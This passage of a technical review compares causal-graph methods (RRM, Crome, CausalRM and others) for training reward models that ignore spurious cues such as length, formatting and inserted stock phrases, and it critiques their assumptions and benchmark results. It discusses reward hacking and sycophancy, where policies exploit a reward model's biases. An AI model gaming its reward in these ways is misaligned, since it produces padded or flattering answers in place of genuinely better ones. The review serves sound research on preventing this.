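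In the review experiments, the accuracy of models trained without a penalty fell sharply as the correlation between sentiment and label moved away from its training value. On the causal data, it fell below chance. Models trained with the matching penalty were more stable but somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked.

The best invariant model isn't always the best model, because it ignores the shared part of the text, such as the detail an enthusiastic reviewer adds, even if that part is useful everywhere. If the association is purely spurious and there is enough overlap between attribute and label, ignoring the shared part doesn't make predictions worse, and the invariant model has the best worst-case performance.

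The guarantee also doesn't cover policy training, which changes the responses, including their content. Even a reward model that is perfectly invariant to length can incorrectly score a kind of answer that no rater has seen.

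## What published graphs permit a reward model to ignore

Several recent methods for training reward models derive a training step from a causal graph. The graphs differ on where style comes from and whether it affects the label, yet better benchmark scores are reported for almost every method.

Two benchmarks recur, RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2. RewardBench contains pairs of responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts. One response in each pair is known to be better, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. AlpacaEval 2 tests policies by having an AI judge compare their answers with GPT-4's. A length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

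### RRM and the arrow from artefact to label

The graph in *RRM* has six nodes: the prompt, the two responses, a contextual signal, an artefact and the label. The prompt and both responses have arrows into the contextual signal, which measures how much better one response answers the prompt than the other. Only the responses have arrows into the artefact, which stands for length, formatting and stock phrases. The signal affects the label, and the artefact may also affect it. Liu and colleagues want a reward model that behaves as if the artefact has no effect on the label.

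They prove that ordinary training data can't always settle the question. Let *S* be the signal and *A* the artefact, and suppose the two are perfectly correlated, so that *A* = *bS* + *a*. Then

$$\sigma(\beta S + \alpha) = \sigma\big((\beta - b)\,S + A + (\alpha - a)\big)$$

The left side gives the artefact no weight and the right side gives it a weight of one, but both predict the same choice in every pair. Real correlations are weaker, but preference datasets don't include measurements of the signal or most artefacts.

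The graph also allows the signal to depend on the responses in any way, so the signal could be defined as the log-odds of the label given the prompt and both responses. The log-odds would include any preference for length, and the artefact would then need no arrow. Whether the arrow exists therefore depends partly on how the signal is defined in words, which cannot be checked against any dataset.

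The training step mixes up prompts and responses. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues take its own two responses and borrow four more from two other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses competes with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response wins.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

In the new pairs, if the prompt asks for a bread recipe, even the worse of the two recipes written for it beats an excellent answer about tax law, and two answers about tax law tie. Bold text does not predict the winner in these pairs, because winners and losers come from the same pool of responses.

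Most of these pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs, up from about 700,000.

The new reward model averaged 84.15% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 80.61% for the ordinary one. Accuracy on the hard chat prompts rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. A policy trained with the new model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 52.49% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.46% for one trained with the ordinary model's labels. The uncontrolled win rate rose much less, from 41.07% to 43.31%, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

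### Whether augmentation removes the arrow

Liu and colleagues also state as a proposition that the graph has no arrow from artefact to label after this augmentation. Their proof is by contradiction. If the arrow existed, the label would depend on the artefact even with the signal or the two responses held fixed, and they argue that the new labels rule this out.

The proof doesn't show that raters ignore length. It holds the two responses fixed, which also fixes their lengths, so the label is trivially independent of length whether or not raters care about it. The added pairs get their labels from a rule, while the original 700,000 pairs keep theirs. If raters chose the longer response in those original pairs because they like length, adding pairs doesn't change that.

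A reward model can even fit all the new labels and still favour length. Suppose it computes

$$r(x,y) = \text{relevance}(x,y) \times \big(10 + \text{length in hundreds of words}\big)$$

where relevance is 1 for a prompt's own responses and 0 for borrowed ones. A prompt's own response always beats a borrowed one, two borrowed responses tie at zero, and the longer of the prompt's own two responses wins.

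The augmentation makes length a worse predictor on average. About 60% of the chosen responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones. In the augmented data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average, probably because of the filter. The filter keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, and a model that scores longer responses higher makes most of its mistakes when the borrowed response is longer.

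Liu and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, so they knew that nobody had chosen a response because of the phrase. When the resulting reward models had to pick the best of 8 or 64 responses, the one trained on augmented data picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did. This is good evidence that the augmentation reduces reliance on a spurious correlation, but weaker evidence about style that raters like.

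The method assumes that whatever makes a response good depends on the prompt, but some qualities don't. A false statement is false under any prompt, yet labeling two borrowed responses a tie teaches the model to ignore which of them contains it. A polite refusal written for one harmful request may also be the best answer to another, but the rule ranks it below a response that complies.

### An arrow from length to label, with independence imposed anyway

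In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are a spurious factor such as length, the prompt and response together, the true reward, and the label. They divide the text into the three parts that Veitch and colleagues defined. A direct arrow from the spurious factor to the label, which RRM tries to remove, represents biased raters. Wang and colleagues require the reward to be independent of the spurious factor outright.

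The direct arrow from length to the label adds a path between length and the part of the text that length does not affect. The label is a collider on that path and blocks it. The arrow therefore makes the labels a biased guide to quality without making quality correlate with length.

To impose independence, Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

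$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, here the distributions of rewards in two bins. The graph permits the model to ignore anything, provided the developer names it as the spurious factor.

In the base graph, length and content share causes, so the rewards from a model that scored only accuracy would still be statistically dependent on length. A penalty on that dependence would push the model away from the correct rewards.

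Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional variant, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They reasoned that developers care most about the policy's ability to produce chosen responses. This variant opens the collider in their own graph. Suppose the more accurate response is longer in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and raters choose it 90% of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter.

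| The chosen response is | Pairs | It is the more accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| longer | 650 | 450 (69%) |
| shorter | 350 | 300 (86%) |

Short responses that win are more accurate than long ones that win, because they won without the help of length. A model that scored only accuracy would give them higher rewards on average, and the conditional penalty would push it to add points for length.

The conditional variant nevertheless did best in the sycophancy experiment. Each prompt contained a question and a user's tentative answer. In 80% of the training pairs the chosen response began with "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% the rejected one did. After training a policy against each reward model, Wang and colleagues generated 50 responses to every test prompt. The table shows how often all 50 contained the phrase.

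| Reward model | Test prompts on which all 50 responses contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

This result occurred because Wang and colleagues attached the phrase according to the label. The label therefore caused the phrase, which makes the data anticausal. The appropriate condition for such data is independence given the label, and the unconditional penalty would punish even a perfect quality score. The experiment therefore supports the theory, but its data don't have the structure of the graph that motivated the method. Also, the user's tentative answer in the prompt template was correct, so the test measures dependence on a phrase, not willingness to agree with mistakes.

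The other experiments fit the same pattern. One test used film and product reviews, whose writers had formed their opinions before writing. The researchers selected reviews so that a topic such as food accompanied positive ones. The conditional variant had the smaller bias for eight of nine topics, although it was less accurate than the ordinary model on film reviews. A test on discrimination used training data from HH-RLHF, where people chose between finished responses. The unconditional variant had the lowest average discrimination score, 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional variant and 0.121 for the ordinary model.

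Wang and colleagues used the Alpaca dataset to study length. Policies trained with either variant achieved better combinations of win rate and length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. With a stronger penalty, the reward models also ranked shorter responses higher. The penalty therefore changed how the models treated length, but a sufficiently strong one could turn a preference for long responses into a preference for short ones.

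### Crome and a true reward without style

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Crome. Its causal graph contains the query, the answer, the true reward and two groups of attributes. The query and the causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the true reward. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, have no arrow into the true reward.

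Srivastava and colleagues distinguish the true reward from the label and define it to exclude style, so no finding about raters' tastes could contradict their graph. If raters like bold text, their labels are an imperfect record of the true reward. The graph does assume something about the world: if other people wrote and labelled the answers, the relation between causal attributes and reward would stay the same, while correlations with style could change.

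This permits the reward model to ignore every attribute that is not on the causal list, and nobody has to name the ignored ones. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, draws up the causal list and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The better version wins each of these pairs. Srivastava and colleagues then attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them ties. For a tie, with Δ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss is

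$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Two answers about volcanoes, one plain and one full of headings, should both be worthless as answers to a question about tax, so the pair can be labelled a tie. The training loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. To minimize the loss, the model has to ignore the headings and any other difference between the answers, even though nobody has listed those differences.

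On RewardBench, a version of Crome that is based on Gemma 2 9B and compares two responses directly reached 87.84% accuracy, compared with 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for an ordinary reward model. The largest gain was on safety. Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 changes in reWordBench, which alters inputs in ways that should not matter, such as by paraphrasing them.

Ties under unrelated questions have the same gap as RRM's. A reward model that multiplies its score for length by relevance satisfies all these ties but still favours longer answers when they are on topic. Srivastava and colleagues tested a more direct alternative. They rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content, kept the original question and labelled the pair a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. But the rewriting is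 imperfect, and labelling answers a tie when their content still differs trains the model to ignore useful differences.

Crome's theoretical analysis also requires that no spurious attribute be an effect of a causal one, but the base graph contradicts this assumption. The analysis shows that, under this assumption and with ideal rewrites, errors in the estimated weights of the causal attributes grow only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. Length can violate the assumption, because a more complete answer is usually longer. If a rewrite adds a missing step and 80 words, the label rewards both. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that either group of attributes can influence the other, and they use the unrelated questions partly to counteract this.

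Having a language model list the causal attributes for each query has an advantage over a blanket rule, because the true reward depends on the query. For example, brevity can be a causal attribute when a user asks for one sentence. But the language model's list replaces the raters' judgment of what matters. If the list for a condolence letter omits warmth, the method has no rewrites that train the reward model to score warmth higher.

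### CausalRM and a graph of the learned reward

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw a graph that looks similar but ends in a different node, the predicted reward, and leaves out the label. The prompt and response determine causal and non-causal factors, and both groups have arrows into the predicted reward. Yang and colleagues want to remove the arrow from the non-causal factors.

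An engineer can remove an arrow into the predicted reward, because that reward is the output of a network and disconnecting an input guarantees that the input has no effect. But no change to the network can remove an arrow from length to a human label, because that arrow describes how people judge responses. The graph can therefore be true of the finished model even if it doesn't show why raters chose as they did.

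The CausalRM method splits a language model's internal representation of the text into two sets of numbers, one causal and one non-causal, and computes the reward from the causal set alone. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both sets together, which keeps either from becoming empty, and a penalty limits how much information the causal set carries. Training also adjusts the non-causal set until an adversary trained to predict the preference from it fails.

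This objective permits the reward model to ignore whatever doesn't help to predict the label, which isn't the same as whatever doesn't cause the label. If raters like length, length helps to predict their choices, and nothing in the objective keeps it out of the causal set. The same can happen if length only correlates with quality that the network measures poorly. The reward would then be independent of the non-causal set, as Yang and colleagues require, but would still rise with length.

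CausalRM predicted preferences somewhat more accurately than an ordinary reward model. On mathematics, its accuracy was 70.1% against 67.9% on familiar data and 85.6% against 83.0% on other benchmarks. On dialogue, its accuracy was 72.3% against 70.6% on familiar data and 62.3% against 59.7% on other benchmarks. A policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of the familiar mathematics questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

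Its average reward for chosen mathematics solutions also barely changed with length, whereas the other reward models tended to penalise longer ones. This is indirect evidence of invariance, because the solutions in different length groups answer different problems. Scoring padded copies of the same solution would be a more direct test.

The result that best supports CausalRM comes from an experiment with another artificial phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in HH-RLHF. In the test data, they added it to 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses.

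| Reward model | Accuracy on the altered familiar test data | Change from training on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM, which limits information but has no split | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

Nothing in the objective gives reason to expect a result this good, since the phrase strongly predicted the label. InfoRM's result suggests that limiting the information explains much of the robustness. The split seems to help too, but the graph doesn't explain why the phrase should end up on the non-causal side, so a developer can't assume that length would end up there as well.

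### Recovering the prompt and rewriting for length

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* reverses one of RRM's arrows, making the artefact a cause of the response rather than an effect. The prompt contains an intention, and the intention and the artefact produce the response. The artefact is independent of the prompt and the intention. A decoder reconstructs the prompt from the response. Because the artefact contains no information about the prompt, the decoder's error should depend only on how well the response reflects the intention.

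The method adds this error to the training loss. Its proposition about the result is revealing:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k \cdot \text{error}(x,y)$$

The ordinary reward is still included in full, along with any bias towards longer responses that it learned. The second term favours responses that stay on the subject, and it can outweigh that bias but doesn't remove it.

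Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83% with Gemma 2 9B. The decoder ranked an original response above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but ranked the chosen response above the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, so the error is almost unrelated to the raters' choices.

The independence assumption conflicts with the arrow from prompt to style in the base graph. A numbered list suggests that the user asked for a recipe or instructions, so the decoder can use formatting to recover the prompt. The method can also fail on harmful requests, where a refusal can look off topic. The researchers switch off the extra term when the chosen response's error is much larger than the rejected one's. They also warn that a response can be on topic but wrong.

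*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) deals only with length. In its graph, the prompt affects content and length, which may also affect each other. Both affect the response, and through it the reward. The crucial assumption is that a language model can change either content or length while preserving the other. If so, any preference between two responses of similar length reflects content, and the reward model may ignore length.

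GPT-4o-mini rewrote 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. A reference reward model judged each pair in place of the original labels, then judged it again after changes in length alone. In 47.43% of the pairs, more than half of the changes reversed its preference. A new reward model was trained on the rewrites that had caused a reversal in these pairs, with the reversed preference as the label. It was also trained to prefer original responses to versions of similar length with worse content.

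The reversals reflect the reference model's preferences, which may differ from the raters'. They also depend on single rewrites, which *RATE* showed can change more than the intended attribute. If lengthening a response also makes its argument less clear, the reversal may be a correct judgment.

The best retrained reward model was right on 50.6% of RewardBench pairs, up from 48.6% but still about chance. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, also about chance. Yet a policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 37.18% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.97% for one trained with the original reward model. Removing a strong preference for length seems to have helped the policy even though the reward model could hardly identify better responses on the benchmarks.

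### What all six graphs leave out

None of the six graphs has a node for the annotator, the selection of pairs or the interface. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's graph includes the annotator's context but has no selection or interface node either.

Selection matters most directly for RRM. Its training data come from a collection that combines eight sources with about 796,000 pairs. The collection's creators removed pairs with similar scores, leaving about 700,000, and such a filter can link quality to length. The pairs used by Kim and colleagues and in the prompt-recovery method come from the same collection. Kim and colleagues then selected pairs by both label and length. This kind of selection distorts choice probabilities, although they replaced the labels afterwards.

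The missing annotator node affects CausalRM because its dialogue model was trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. Features that reveal which half a prompt comes from help predict the label, so they can enter the causal set even though they are only proxies for the rater's instructions.

Liu and colleagues randomly swap the two responses during training, so their reward model can't learn to favour a position. Swapping does not undo how on-screen position or formatting influenced the original raters.

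### Whether better scores justify a graph

The researchers defend their graphs mainly with results. If a graph wrongly classified a useful attribute as spurious, a reward model trained to ignore that attribute should become less accurate. Instead, accuracy usually rises, often on benchmarks whose data was not used in training. Srivastava and colleagues add that Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, by 85.15% to 82.53%, when a weaker language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the rewrites. They suggest that the method's strength may therefore come from its causal design, and not only from the language model's knowledge.

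Higher RewardBench scores are reasonable evidence that the methods are useful, but much weaker evidence that the arrows are correct. RewardBench's standard for the better response mostly disregards length, so a reward model that stops favouring length will tend to score higher in either of two cases. In the first, length merely accompanied quality in the training data, and the disputed arrow from length to label is absent. In the second, the arrow is present because the raters preferred longer responses, though the benchmark's creators did not.

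Length-controlled win rates have the same limitation, because the adjustment already treats length as irrelevant. RRM's policy gained 19 points on the controlled measure and only 2 on the uncontrolled one. Which figure is closer to the true improvement depends on whether people want the extra words, which the graph was supposed to show.

Methods based on contradictory graphs also produce similar gains. Style is an effect of the response in RRM, but in the prompt-recovery method it is a cause of the response and independent of the prompt. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from style to the label, and Liu and colleagues try to eliminate that arrow. These graphs can't all describe the same labels, so a higher score isn't enough to confirm any one of them.

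The training steps also change more than the graph requires. RRM more than triples the data and concentrates on pairs that an ordinary model gets wrong, and these changes might help without any causal reasoning. This is consistent with one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, in which leaving out the ties, which they derived from the graph, lowered the length-controlled win rate only from 52.49% to 51.73% and slightly improved the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench. A fairer test of the graph would compare RRM with training on the same number of equally difficult new pairs chosen without the graph.

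In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RRM raised accuracy on safety prompts from 78.54% to 83.90%, but accuracy fell in two replications. It fell from 77.48% to 74.70% when Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on UltraFeedback with a similar model, and from 89.73% to 80.95% in the prompt-recovery study, which had to adapt RRM to a Bradley-Terry model. The rule that a borrowed refusal always loses may partly explain these drops, but the studies also differ in data and training. If the increase is counted as evidence for the graph, the drops must be counted as evidence against it.

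Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with correlated attributes shows why accuracy on familiar data is an especially poor test. Tests on altered inputs, such as reWordBench, are better. For CausalRM they check the right arrow, because its graph describes the model. A graph that ends in a human label can be tested directly by changing the style attribute and asking people to choose again. None of the six methods comes with such an experiment.

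| Method | Assumption that does the work | What the model may ignore | Training step | What fails if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, by Liu and colleagues | Quality depends on the prompt, and artefacts depend only on the responses | Anything that doesn't depend on the prompt | Add pairs with borrowed responses, which lose or tie | The model learns to ignore errors and to reject refusals that would suit several prompts |
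| Causal reward model, by Wang and colleagues | The part of the text that style does not affect is unrelated to style | A style attribute that the developer names | Penalise differences in reward between levels of the attribute | The penalty removes real quality that accompanies the attribute |
| Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues | A stable true reward depends only on the query and listed causal attributes | Everything not on the list | Rewrite one causal attribute at a time, and add ties under unrelated questions | Rewrites reward style that changes with content, and wanted qualities missing from the list get no support |
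| CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues | The factors that predict preferences are the causal ones | Whatever doesn't help to predict the label | Split the representation and use only one part for the reward | Length stays in the reward if it predicts choices |
| Prompt recovery, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* | Artefacts are independent of the prompt | Style that contains no information about the prompt | Favour responses from which a decoder can recover the prompt | Formatting typical of a request earns reward, and refusals lose it |
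| Length rewrites, by Kim and colleagues | A rewrite can change length and preserve content | Length | Reverse preferences that change with length alone | Side effects of rewriting produce wrong labels |
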